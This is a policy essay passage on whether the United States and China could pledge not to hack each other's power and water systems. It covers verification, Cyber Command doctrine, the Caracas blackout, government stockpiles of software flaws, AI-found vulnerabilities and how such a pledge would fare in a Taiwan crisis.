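These methods could help enforce a promise not to train a model above a certain size. But a restraint pledge concerns how people use a model after training, and the same model could repair one water company's software and break into another's. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring a finished model is hard because inspectors would have to know about and watch every copy. Their most promising idea is to keep the model locked inside a closely monitored data centre, which is impossible for a model that anyone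 can already download.

Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that uses thousands of high-end chips over several months, and say their methods would not necessarily verify rules on smaller uses. An attack on a few utilities could easily fall below that scale. Its power use could fall within the meters' margin of error, and so few people might take part that no colleague could report them. The chip features and data taps might also cover small uses if they kept every copy of a model encrypted and contained. Even then, an inspector reading the logs would have to tell an attack from a security test, and the logs would not show a break-in by an officer who didn't use AI.

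### Is an unverified promise worth making?

The usual view in arms control is that an adversary will probably cheat without adequate verification, leaving the United States at a disadvantage. A National Academies report applies this view to cyberattacks. The counterargument is that a promise can restrain a government by making it more damaging to get caught. If American engineers find a Chinese implant in a water plant today, Beijing denies it and little else happens. If Xi had personally promised that there would be none, the same discovery would embarrass him, so he might want fewer implants even if they were no more likely to be found.

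There is some evidence that governments hold back without anyone checking. In March 2011 the Obama administration considered disabling Libya's air defences with a cyberattack before the NATO bombing campaign. *Arms Control in Cyberspace?* (Litwak and King, 2015) reports that the administration decided against this because it feared that Russia and others would cite the precedent. Weeks later the administration also rejected a smaller operation to blind Pakistani radar during the raid on Osama bin Laden. But the same administration had stepped up the Stuxnet attacks on Iran's centrifuges. Fear of a precedent seems to have mattered much less when Washington badly wanted the result than when it had other ways to achieve it.

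Goldsmith was skeptical of softer norms, writing that "anonymity is a norm destroyer", since a government that expects to stay hidden has no reason to fear the consequences of exposure. The objection is strong where defenders rarely find implants or cannot tell who left them. It has weakened somewhat since 2015, because investigators have repeatedly found Volt Typhoon and several governments have blamed China. It also applies less to a large campaign than to a single break-in.

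Supporters of cyber arms control point out that nuclear verification once looked just as hopeless. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over uranium because it thought nothing less could detect cheating. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, and some people predicted that arms control would never succeed, as The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* recounts. Later treaties worked partly because they required less and partly because satellites could count missile silos. A cyber pledge could also require less, but negotiators have no way to count implants. AI tools that search utilities' networks cheaply might provide one, though hackers will use AI to hide from them.

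Cheating on a pledge about water plants would do less harm than cheating on a nuclear treaty, because a country that kept its word would lose only some access it might want in a war. It would still have its missiles, its hackers and its own sensors. Beijing could probably hide implants in a few carefully chosen plants for years, but it would have much more trouble hiding the hundreds it would need to threaten the whole United States at once.

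## Can the United States keep its cyber doctrine and make such a pledge?

Washington could promise to stay out of Chinese power and water systems and still keep most of its cyber doctrine. Since 2018, American military hackers have followed persistent engagement, the practice of operating continuously in foreign networks to counter adversaries before they strike. Most of this work targets other hackers, so a narrow pledge would not restrict it. The pledge would conflict more with the use of cyberattacks to support ordinary military operations, a practice American officials have openly praised in 2026.

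### Why the military stopped waiting for attacks

Before 2018 the US government mostly responded to hackers after they had done damage, with indictments, sanctions and public accusations. It also relied on the threat of retaliation, which may have prevented a blackout but did not prevent the theft of government personnel records, the attack on Sony Pictures or Russian interference in the 2016 election. Each operation fell short of an act of war, so rivals could keep making small gains without much fear of a military response.

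In March 2018, Cyber Command, the US military's hacking force, set out an alternative in *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*. It warned that the United States risked losing its superiority in cyberspace, on which its superiority on land, at sea and in the air partly depended, and proposed to "shape adversary behavior through persistent integrated operations". That year's Defense Department strategy charged the command with persistent engagement and "defending forward", according to the Department of War's *'Persistent Engagement' Strategy Paying Dividends, Cybercom General Says*. Defending forward means confronting a threat close to where it starts, usually in somebody else's network.

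Suppose PLA hackers plan to break into an American city's water utility through a rented server in Singapore. Under the older approach, American officials might not have learned about the break-in until the utility did. Under the new one, Cyber Command would try to get into the server first. Its operators could read the list of targets and warn the utility, copy the hackers' tools so that security companies could block them, or wipe the server before the attack. If a friendly government invited them, they could also search its networks for the hackers.

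It is hard to say how well the doctrine works. The command's own general thought it was producing results, but Volt Typhoon stayed inside some American networks for most of the doctrine's first six years.

The rules on approval also changed in 2018. President Obama's 2012 directive had required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. President Trump replaced it with a secret directive that, as officials have described it, lets the defense secretary approve many of them. Congress then classed secret military hacking as a "traditional military activity", so it does not need the presidential order that covert action requires.

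This delegation could undermine a pledge, because a president might promise restraint in good faith without knowing about an operation that broke the promise. The simplest remedy would be for the president to take back the power to approve any operation inside protected infrastructure.

### The strategy of March 2026

The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) put the same ideas in harsher language. It promised to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems" and to "raise the costs for their aggression". Vish calls this deterrence by cost imposition, meaning that attackers hold back because they expect reprisals to outweigh their gains. The alternative, deterrence by denial, relies on making systems harder to break into. American governments have long used both, she writes, but this version is "more rhetorically ferocious" than any before it.

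Analysts disagree about how much has changed apart from the rhetoric. All six parts of the strategy mirror earlier policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026). The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* describes an evolution that began in 2018 and continued under President Biden. But *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the priority on pre-emptive disruption a major departure. The first two seem more accurate where hackers are concerned, because Cyber Command was already trying to disrupt them before they struck.

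The bigger change is in the other work the military wants its hackers to do. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, said in September that the military now used cyber operations "not just" against other hackers, "but actually as an integrated tool of cyber warfare". Otto (2026) reports in *Pentagon cyber chief* that commanders are asking her for far more of these operations than the force can carry out. Earlier that month, the Pentagon was preparing a strategy under which officers would plan airstrikes and the disruption of an enemy's computers together, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026). Officials pointed to operations in Venezuela and Iran as examples.

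In August Trump also authorised agencies to hire security companies to spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their networks. His memorandum excludes groups directly linked to foreign governments and forbids operations that cause death or serious injury (SC Media, *Trump allows private companies to conduct cyber operations against criminals*, 2026). Critics warned that the programme could cause escalation and confusion over who was responsible (Coker, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, 2026). This could happen with China, whose campaigns seem to use freelancers whom an American contractor might mistake for ordinary criminals. If a pledge covered operations that a government "knowingly supports", it would bind these American companies as well as Chinese ones.

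### Limits that nobody writes down

Some supporters of persistent engagement think it can produce restraint without a pledge. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett developed the theory behind the doctrine, and Cyber Command consulted Harknett on its 2018 paper, according to the National Security Archive (2018). The three argue that because networks connect everyone, rivals are in constant contact, and a state that waits loses ground to one that keeps acting. But neither side wants a war, so each learns from the other's reactions how far it can go. Over time, both come to expect some kinds of hacking and avoid others. This is tacit bargaining, a Cold War idea that rivals can reach an understanding through their actions, without a signed agreement.

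Tacit limits are practical because neither government has to define critical infrastructure or admit to anything, and the limits can change as technology does. There is also some evidence for them. The United States and China have spied on each other for decades, but neither is publicly known to have blacked out the other's cities.

That record is also a reason not to rely on tacit limits alone. If the two governments have learned any rule about power grids from years of contact, it seems to be that attacks are off limits but implants are not. American officials have removed malware from routers, published warnings and briefed allies, yet Volt Typhoon has kept building hidden networks. A tacit limit is also hard to learn when the other side cannot see the restraint. If Cyber Command considers breaking into a Chinese power company's network and decides not to, Beijing has no way of knowing.

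A written pledge could include the tacit rule against blackouts, which both governments already seem to follow. They could then spend most of their negotiating effort on access to infrastructure networks, which contact between them has not limited.

Critics have doubted from the beginning that persistent engagement calms rivals. Jason Healey of Columbia University asked in 2019 whether it might instead provoke them into hitting back harder. If the PLA loses a server, it may become more careful, or it may build ten more and pick a more damaging target. Nobody outside the two governments has enough evidence to say which happens more often.

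The United States also faces a charge of hypocrisy, because its officials condemn Chinese hackers for entering American networks while its own doctrine calls for operating continuously in foreign ones. The charge is weak when Americans go after hackers' servers, because a server used to attack a water plant is a different target from the plant. It is much stronger when Americans enter a power grid. In June 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed code inside Russia's grid, partly as a warning to Moscow. Trump said the story was untrue. If it was true, American hackers had done in Russia what Washington accuses Volt Typhoon of doing in the United States.

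### Four operations under a pledge

The table compares a promise not to cut off essential civilian services with a promise that also adopts Vish's ban on presence in utilities' control systems.

| American operation | No disruption of services | No disruption and no presence |
|---|---|---|
| Watching Chinese hackers in their own networks | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disabling the hackers' servers | Allowed if civilians keep essential services | Allowed if civilians keep essential services |
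| Keeping access to a Chinese power grid | Allowed until someone uses it | Forbidden |
| Cutting off the grid | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Neither version of the pledge would stop the United States from watching hackers, which is the core of persistent engagement and one of the few ways to find out whether Beijing is keeping its promise. In theory, PLA hackers could hide from American spies by running their operations through a Chinese water plant's controls, which the ban on presence would protect. But that would put their own city's water at risk, and the pledge could remove protection from any plant used that way.

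Disabling servers requires more care, because the hackers may use the same data centre as hospitals. Even spying can disrupt systems, as Trump's August memorandum acknowledges, so the pledge's rule on accidents would have to cover spying too.

The two versions of the pledge differ only on whether a country may keep access to the other's grid. A ban on keeping access would require the United States to change its practice if it has implants in Chinese utilities. The ban would reach both of the organisations most likely to have them, Cyber Command and the NSA, because one officer commands both and could order both to give up their access. U.S. Cyber Command told Congress in 2026 that this arrangement let its commander decide "at the speed of war". But because the same officer is in charge of spying and sabotage, Chinese engineers who found an American implant could learn little about its purpose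 from knowing which organisation had installed it.

A ban on shutting down the power grid would hardly limit persistent engagement, because American hackers can disrupt Chinese hackers without blacking out a city. It would be more limiting under Sutton's idea of cyber operations as an integrated tool, as the raid on Caracas suggests.

### What is known about the Caracas blackout

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Much of the city lost power during the raid. Trump said the lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had provided "different effects" to "create a pathway" for the force, according to RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*. Neither man said in those remarks that hackers had cut the power.

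Unnamed officials were more direct, telling The New York Times that cyberattacks had turned off the lights and disrupted air defence radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. They also said that American hackers had restored most of the power within minutes, although some neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was staying had none for up to three days, according to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated*. In Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), former officials said the blackout looked like the work of military hackers, but the article also describes Venezuela's grid as exceptionally fragile.

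Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* cites photographs and videos of serious damage to at least three substations. Experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks could explain the outages without any hacking. Both may have played a part, with hackers causing the brief citywide blackout and damaged substations keeping the power off near the base. Caine's remarks make a cyber operation of some kind seem very likely, but nobody has shown publicly which outages it caused.

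The White House has encouraged other governments to believe the more impressive account of the raid. In its March strategy, it boasted of leaving adversaries "blind and uncomprehending" during the operation and said adversaries were "on notice". A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that Washington is willing to cut a capital's power without declaring war, and that it considers the result a success worth repeating.

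If officials are right that the power came back within minutes, the operation was also fairly restrained. But a pledge could hardly permit short blackouts, because when the power goes out, neither hospital staff nor a government deciding how to respond can know whether it will return in ten minutes or three days.

A promise about "each other's" infrastructure would not have covered Venezuela, so the United States could repeat the Caracas operation there or in Cuba without breaking it. A promise not to cut off civilians "anywhere" would rule out such operations, but Washington would be much more reluctant to sign it.

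### The Iran war

The United States and Israel launched their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, American military leaders repeatedly said that cyber and space operations had helped prepare for and coordinate the first air attacks and guide precise strikes. These statements establish that hackers supported the bombing, but they do not confirm the Iranian delegate's charge at the UN in July that cyber operations had attacked civilian infrastructure. The delegate did not separate American operations from Israeli ones.

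By September American officials were also dealing with an apparently extensive Iran-linked campaign to get into water systems and other infrastructure, Defense One reported. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, had said in March that the new strategy was meant to change how adversaries weighed the risks of attacking such targets, according to GovCIO Media's *U.S. Cyber Strategy Aims to Reset Adversaries’ Risk Calculus Amid Iran Threats*. If that was the aim, the strategy had not worked on Iran. But a country already under bombardment has little left to fear from a cyber reprisal, so Iran's case is weaker evidence of whether threats would work on China.

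CSIS expects Beijing to conclude from the war that data centres and satellite systems are important targets. That would make a pledge harder to negotiate, because the PLA would see American digital infrastructure as part of American air power. In July the Chinese foreign ministry complained that a taboo on cyber warfare had been broken. It named no culprit, but the complaint may have been partly about Caracas and Iran.

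### Would Washington give up a deterrent?

American officers have a serious argument for keeping access to Chinese grids. If China can black out American cities and the United States can do the same in return, Beijing has a reason not to attack first. Sutton also says that cyber operations give leaders options "below the level of armed conflict" before they turn to bombs. A president who gave up this access might have only weaker responses, such as sanctions, or much more dangerous ones. And if Beijing secretly kept its own implants, the United States would have given up its access and gotten nothing in return.

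An implant makes a poor deterrent, however, because it works only while it stays secret. Beijing cannot fear an implant it doesn't know about, and if Washington reveals it, Chinese engineers will remove it. American hackers' general reputation for being able to get in could deter Beijing, and they would keep that reputation after leaving Chinese networks. The White House also says in its strategy that it will not limit its responses to "the 'cyber' realm". It could answer a blackout in Ohio with sanctions or missiles, so it does not need to cause one in Shanghai.

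Vish argues that holding infrastructure at risk in peacetime is "inherently destabilizing". As with intrusions into nuclear command systems, a government that found implants in its infrastructure during a crisis might decide to strike first. The intruder would also be tempted to strike first, because defenders might remove the implants at any moment. Two countries with access to each other's grids could therefore be less safe than two without it, even if neither wanted a fight.

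Nobody can tell from the public record whether American access to Chinese infrastructure has deterred anything, but whatever access the United States has did not keep Volt Typhoon out of American utilities. An implant in a Chinese grid seems to have little value as a deterrent. It would be much more useful to an officer who had to cut power to a naval base in the first hour of a war, and he would want the access in place years before.

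## What would a pledge require of each government's stock of software flaws?

Hackers who want access to a power company often begin with a software flaw. The most useful flaws are zero-days, which have no fix yet. A government that discovers one can tell the software's maker, which will usually write a fix for all its customers, or keep it secret for its own hackers to use. A restraint pledge would not require either country to give up its saved flaws, because a country that promised to stay out of water plants could still use them against many other targets. But the pledge would remove one reason for keeping some of them.

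Both countries run much of the same software, so a government that keeps a flaw secret so it can use it also leaves its own country exposed. If the NSA finds a flaw in a firewall used by both a PLA hacking unit and a water utility in Ohio, it can keep using the flaw against the unit only by leaving the utility vulnerable to anyone else who finds it.

In 2017 Rob Joyce, who ran cyber policy at the White House, wrote that the government had to keep some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered". But flaws kept secret can leak. The NSA had reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years when hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but North Korean hackers still used the flaw in May to spread WannaCry, which locked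 computers in British hospitals that had not installed the fix.

### How Washington decides

The United States published the rules of its review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in November 2017. An agency that finds or buys a zero-day sends it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing or keeping it. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day, and any agency with a stake in the flaw has five more business days to agree or object. If they cannot settle an objection, a board of ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.

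The board includes the CIA and the Defense Department, which use software flaws. It also includes the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury, which worry about the networks, power lines and banks that a stockpiled flaw leaves open to attack. The Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees drinking water, has no seat.

Board members weigh four considerations. The first is defence, which includes how widely people use the product, how easily someone else could find the flaw, how much harm an attacker could do and whether users would install a fix. The other three are the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations, the damage to relations with companies if the secret came out, and the effect on relations with other countries. If the board votes to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If it votes to keep the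 flaw, it reviews the decision every year. Agreements with foreign partners or with the seller can limit what the board discloses.

The secretariat writes an annual report, and Congress later required a count of disclosures. The first public count, released in 2025, showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had gone through the review in earlier years. It did not include the number of flaws the government kept, so outsiders cannot tell whether 39 was most of the flaws or a small share.

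The review now faces pressure from two directions. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that the coming surge in AI-found flaws means the government must change how it keeps them for offensive use. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) compares how the two countries acquire zero-days. According to *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025), that report suggests Washington needs a stronger supply of working attacks to remain competitive.

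The main American change of 2026 concerns how software flaws are fixed. On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to pool and rank flaws found by government and industry. It brings together CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department to coordinate fixes, but it cannot order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The White House had not said which agency would run it or how it would protect the data. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. After a contracting failure in 2025, some in Congress also want to put into law CISA's role in the public system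 for numbering known flaws, according to DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026).

### Where Chinese reports go

Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies doing business in China to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovery. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry. They also may not release code that shows how to exploit a flaw or exaggerate how serious it is. In December 2021, regulators enforced the rules by suspending a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company, which had failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in software worldwide.

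*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, gives the best account of what happens next. The ministry must share its reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team. CNCERT runs its own database and passes reports to partner organisations, including a PLA contractor linked to the hack of the American insurer Anthem, a university centre that studies both attack and defence, and the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau.

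The Ministry of State Security runs a separate database, to which 151 Chinese security companies contribute. Cary and Del Rosso added up the companies' quotas and found that they must report at least 1,955 flaws to the ministry each year, including at least 141 critical ones. These are contractual minimums, so the real number could be higher, or lower if the ministry does not enforce them. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the ministry was delaying publication of serious flaws while its hackers used them. The database's older monthly reports later disappeared from its website.

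Published flaws in industrial control systems suggest the same thing. CNCERT's database used to list a few hundred a year, but in 2022 it listed ten. One foreign manufacturer told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported the flaws it found in its own products to the Chinese ministry but received none that others had found. Cary and Del Rosso saw no sign that entries appeared later, once makers had issued patches, as they would have if the rules had only made CNCERT wait for fixes before publishing.

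*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, was already more definite. It states that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* concludes that the law gives the state first access to zero-days and probably sustains one of the world's largest reserves of them. All these sources are American, and none traces a particular report from a company to a break-in at a utility. They do establish that state security can read the reports, and it would be strange if an intelligence service read them and never used one.

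Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that the system also has a defensive use. If Chinese security companies can see reports before a fix exists, they can watch for attackers trying to exploit the flaw. Beijing does not appear to have relaxed the 48-hour rule since 2021. The databases are now also part of the dispute over AI. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a back door in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

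### How long a secret lasts

Keeping a flaw secret for later use makes sense only if nobody else finds it soon. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart of about 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016, estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile within a year. At that rate, about 75 percent of a government's stockpile would still be secret after five years (0.943 to the fifth power). If outsiders found half of the remaining flaws each year, only about 3 percent would still be secret.

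The 5.7 percent figure is not fully consistent with RAND's other results. It implies that outsiders would find 56 percent of the flaws over fourteen years, but CyberScoop reports that RAND put the share at only 40 percent. RAND also found that a flaw lasts 6.9 years on average, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. If the rate is steady, that suggests about 13.5 percent of flaws are lost each year.

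| Share lost each year | Left after one year, from 100 | Left after five years | New flaws needed each year to keep 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's one-year figure) | 94 | 75 | 6 |
| 13.5% (from RAND's average life) | 87 | 48 | 13 or 14 |
| 50% (assumed) | 50 | 3 | 50 |

It is not absurd to assume a loss of half a year's stock. Brown of Exodus, a company that sells zero-days, told Motherboard that the average life he saw was closer to one year (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*), and that was before AI could find flaws by itself. RAND's data were also small and possibly unusual, as Lawfare notes. They recorded when flaws became public, so they would have missed cases where a rival intelligence service found the same flaw and kept it secret.

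AI has probably made it more common for separate teams to find the same flaw. In autumn 2026 the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Another company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a related one, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. One case is not enough to estimate a rate, but teams searching the same popular code with similar models will presumably find the same flaws more often.

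The last column of the table suggests that AI would not necessarily make stockpiles worthless, because a government can also use it to replace the flaws it loses. If flaws were lost at the assumed rate instead of RAND's, a government would need to find nearly nine times as many new ones a year to keep its stock level. An agency whose AI found ten times as many would end up with more flaws than before, even though each lasted a much shorter time. Neither government publishes how many it finds, so outsiders can't tell whether AI is increasing or reducing their stocks.

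Faster discovery of flaws could lead to more pre-positioning. An officer who expects a flaw to stay secret for ten years can save it for a war. If he expects it to stay secret for only one, he has a reason to break in now and steal passwords, so that he keeps his access after the maker fixes the flaw. This is an argument for Elizabeth Vish's ban on presence in control systems.

### Fixes that never reach the plant

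Attackers can keep using a software flaw after the software's maker learns of it, until someone writes a fix and every customer installs it. Both steps have gone badly in 2026. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* put the year's total above 100,000 by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the rise to AI. Most of these flaws will never hurt anyone, but the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent, which is about 1,400 flaws.

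VulnCheck also went through Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a repair rate of about 4 percent, though some of the reports were recent and the ledger may not list every completed fix. Large companies can do better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, according to Krebs on Security. But much of the software that everyone depends on is maintained by a handful of volunteers. Hsiao (2026), in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*, reports that analysts also worried that Gold Eagle might find more flaws without getting them fixed.

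Industrial plants install fixes even more slowly. An engineer may have to shut down a pump or turbine to update its controller, and will want to test the update first in case it stops the plant. Many utilities wait for planned maintenance, and some run controllers so old that the maker no longer writes fixes. For these utilities, it matters little whether a flaw is a zero-day or already known. Volt Typhoon entered Littleton's utility through an unpatched firewall, so a government could give up every zero-day it held and still get into plants like that one.

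### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A more awkward case arose on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also backed a faster move (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

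*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. After that week, in a joint statement on the 5th, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They also moved up their own switch to the new standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

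The companies had good reason to keep the attack secret. No single maker can patch a mathematical weakness, so every bank, website and utility that relies on the affected methods has to replace them. If the companies had published the attack, criminals would have had it long before most of those organizations had finished. The public warning also helps China, because Chinese banks and power companies now know they should switch too, and the post-quantum standards are open to anyone.

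Beijing could still point out that American companies gave the American government a private head start of unknown length. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record, while China has had only press statements. The companies did not say whether the NSA had promised not to use the weaknesses during the head start. Washington has complained for years that China's 48-hour rule gives Chinese spies the same kind of advantage. The American companies shared their discovery voluntarily, while Chinese companies are required to share theirs. That is a real difference, but it does not make a Chinese utility with vulnerable equipment any safer.

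### Terms that might work

The most useful pledge would commit each government to report flaws in industrial control software to the companies that make it. If the United States had promised not to attack Chinese pump controls, it would have little use in China for a flaw that works only on such controls. It might still want the flaw for use against Iran or North Korea, and the American board would have to decide whether that was worth leaving American utilities vulnerable. Neither country could check the other's stock. But if investigators caught a Chinese unit using an unreported controller flaw, they would have evidence of a breach without having to prove what the unit meant to do.

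Negotiators could easily overlook how China's reporting rule would affect this promise. If the NSA reports a controller flaw to a maker that does business in China, the maker has to tell the Chinese industry ministry within 48 hours, probably long before a fix exists. The flaw could then reach state security through CNCERT. An American disclosure meant to protect both countries' water plants would then give Chinese hackers a few weeks or months to exploit the flaw. So the promise would also have to commit Beijing to keeping reports about control systems away from its intelligence services. Washington would have to make the same commitment for Gold Eagle, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, takes part in it. Each side would have to trust the other to comply.

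Washington might also have to make it easier for Chinese researchers to report flaws. Cary and Del Rosso cite earlier Atlantic Council research which found that reports from certain Chinese companies fell significantly after the US put those companies on a trade blacklist. The United States would give up almost nothing by granting a written exemption for flaw reports.

Under a shared patching window, both governments would promise not to exploit a reported flaw for a fixed period. This resembles the catch-up period proposed in *Before parity*, but applies to one flaw at a time. The right length is hard to set. If outsiders find half of all flaws within a year, they will find about 16 percent within 90 days, the traditional deadline for makers, and about 6 percent within 30. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, is shortening its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days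 in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). A plant that installs updates once a year needs far longer. The governments could let makers publish quickly and still forbid their own hackers to use a control-system flaw for a year or more, since the ban binds only the governments.

The window would also have to let software makers decide who learns of a flaw first. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's plan for handling AI-found flaws gives that decision to the software's maintainers. Many maintainers would refuse to cooperate if they thought two governments were reading their reports.

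Requiring each government to notify the other's emergency response team of software flaws is probably the riskiest term for Washington, though it sounds like the simplest. An American warning about an unfixed flaw would go to China's team, CNCERT, which shares reports with the Beijing office of China's state security ministry. Under UN norms, states should not use such teams for malicious activity, but Washington would want a stronger assurance. It could begin with flaws that criminals are already exploiting, since a warning about those would tell an attacker little. A notice could name the product and a temporary protection, such as disconnecting it from the internet, without explaining how the attack works. Xiao has already suggested that the two governments set up a way to notify each other of AI vulnerabilities, so Beijing might accept limited notices of this kind before it would discuss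 the flaws its intelligence services keep.

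## Would a peacetime pledge survive a Taiwan crisis?

In 2015, American and Chinese officials reportedly discussed a pledge against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but it would have applied only in peacetime. A Taiwan crisis could involve weeks of military exercises, ship inspections and blockade before any fighting began. If the pledge did not define "peacetime", each government could decide for itself when peace had ended.

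"Peacetime" could have at least three meanings. It could last until one country declares war. Congress last did that in 1942, so by this definition the United States fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq during peacetime. It could last until American and Chinese forces are in an armed conflict, which is when the law of war begins to apply. Or each government could decide for itself when a threat was serious enough to end peacetime, which would let either one end the pledge whenever it wanted.

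| Stage of the crisis | Until a declared war | Until an armed conflict between the two | Until either side sees a grave threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large exercises | Binds | Binds | Either may leave |
| Customs quarantine of Taiwan | Binds | Binds | Either may leave |
| Blockade of Taiwan | Binds | Binds until American forces join the fighting | Either may leave |
| First shots between the two | Binds | Probably lapses | Lapses |

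A peacetime ban on attacks would still let both sides prepare them. Kania (2016) therefore suggested, in *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order?*, banning all cyber operations, in peace or war, against some infrastructure, such as civilian nuclear sites.

### From exercises to first shots

On 29 December 2025 China began Justice Mission 2025, an exercise around Taiwan, and closed areas of sea and air for live fire the next day (Erickson 2025, *The Pentagon's New China Report*). The pledge would still hold during an exercise like that, because neither country would gain much from blacking out a city, which would only put the other on alert.

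Both countries would be tempted to check and improve their access, though. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) explains that most serious cyberattacks need long preparation inside the target's network, and that a hacker who starts after a crisis has begun is almost certainly too late. Defenders also search harder in a crisis, so they are more likely to find intruders just when leaders are most suspicious. In 1998, during tensions with Iraq, American officials found hackers in military logistics networks and feared they would disrupt troop deployments, but the hackers were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

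Suppose Beijing next announces a customs quarantine, requiring ships bound for Taiwan to clear Chinese customs first, and the Chinese coast guard turns some of them back. Beijing would call this policing, and the pledge would still bind unless each side could judge for itself whether peacetime had ended. If Washington prepared to escort merchant ships, a Chinese officer might propose causing a short blackout in an American city as a warning. But that would ruin Beijing's claim to be enforcing customs rules, and it could turn Americans who had ignored the dispute against China. American hackers might want to disable the Chinese coast guard's dispatch system, which a pledge on civilian services would allow as long as the ports and cities kept running.

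The people who decide on cyber operations might not be those who negotiated the pledge. In Washington, the defence secretary can approve many of them unless the president takes that power back. In Beijing, according to Buchanan and Cunningham, military reforms in 2015 and 2016 helped top leaders tighten their control of the PLA's hackers, but the foreign ministry probably cannot veto an operation.

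Both sides would be most tempted to break the pledge during a blockade. If the Chinese navy closed Taiwan's ports by force, American ships might begin loading on the West Coast. Chinese hackers who wanted to delay the ships would have to disrupt ports, railways or power before they sailed, because access to those systems would be much less useful afterwards. American officers could have the same reason to cut power to Chinese naval bases. Each side would know this, and might strike early because it expected the other to.

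A peacetime pledge would probably lapse once American and Chinese forces shot at each other, but even that could be disputed. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. Neither government treated the collision as the start of a war, but a pledge that ended with the first death would no longer have bound either of them.

It would be safer to leave out the word "peacetime" and keep the pledge in force until one government gives several days' written notice of withdrawal. A government planning a surprise attack would not give notice, but it couldn't claim afterwards that the pledge had already lapsed. Before attacking, an officer who wanted to follow the rules would have to persuade his president or party leader to end a public commitment.

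### What Chinese officers are taught

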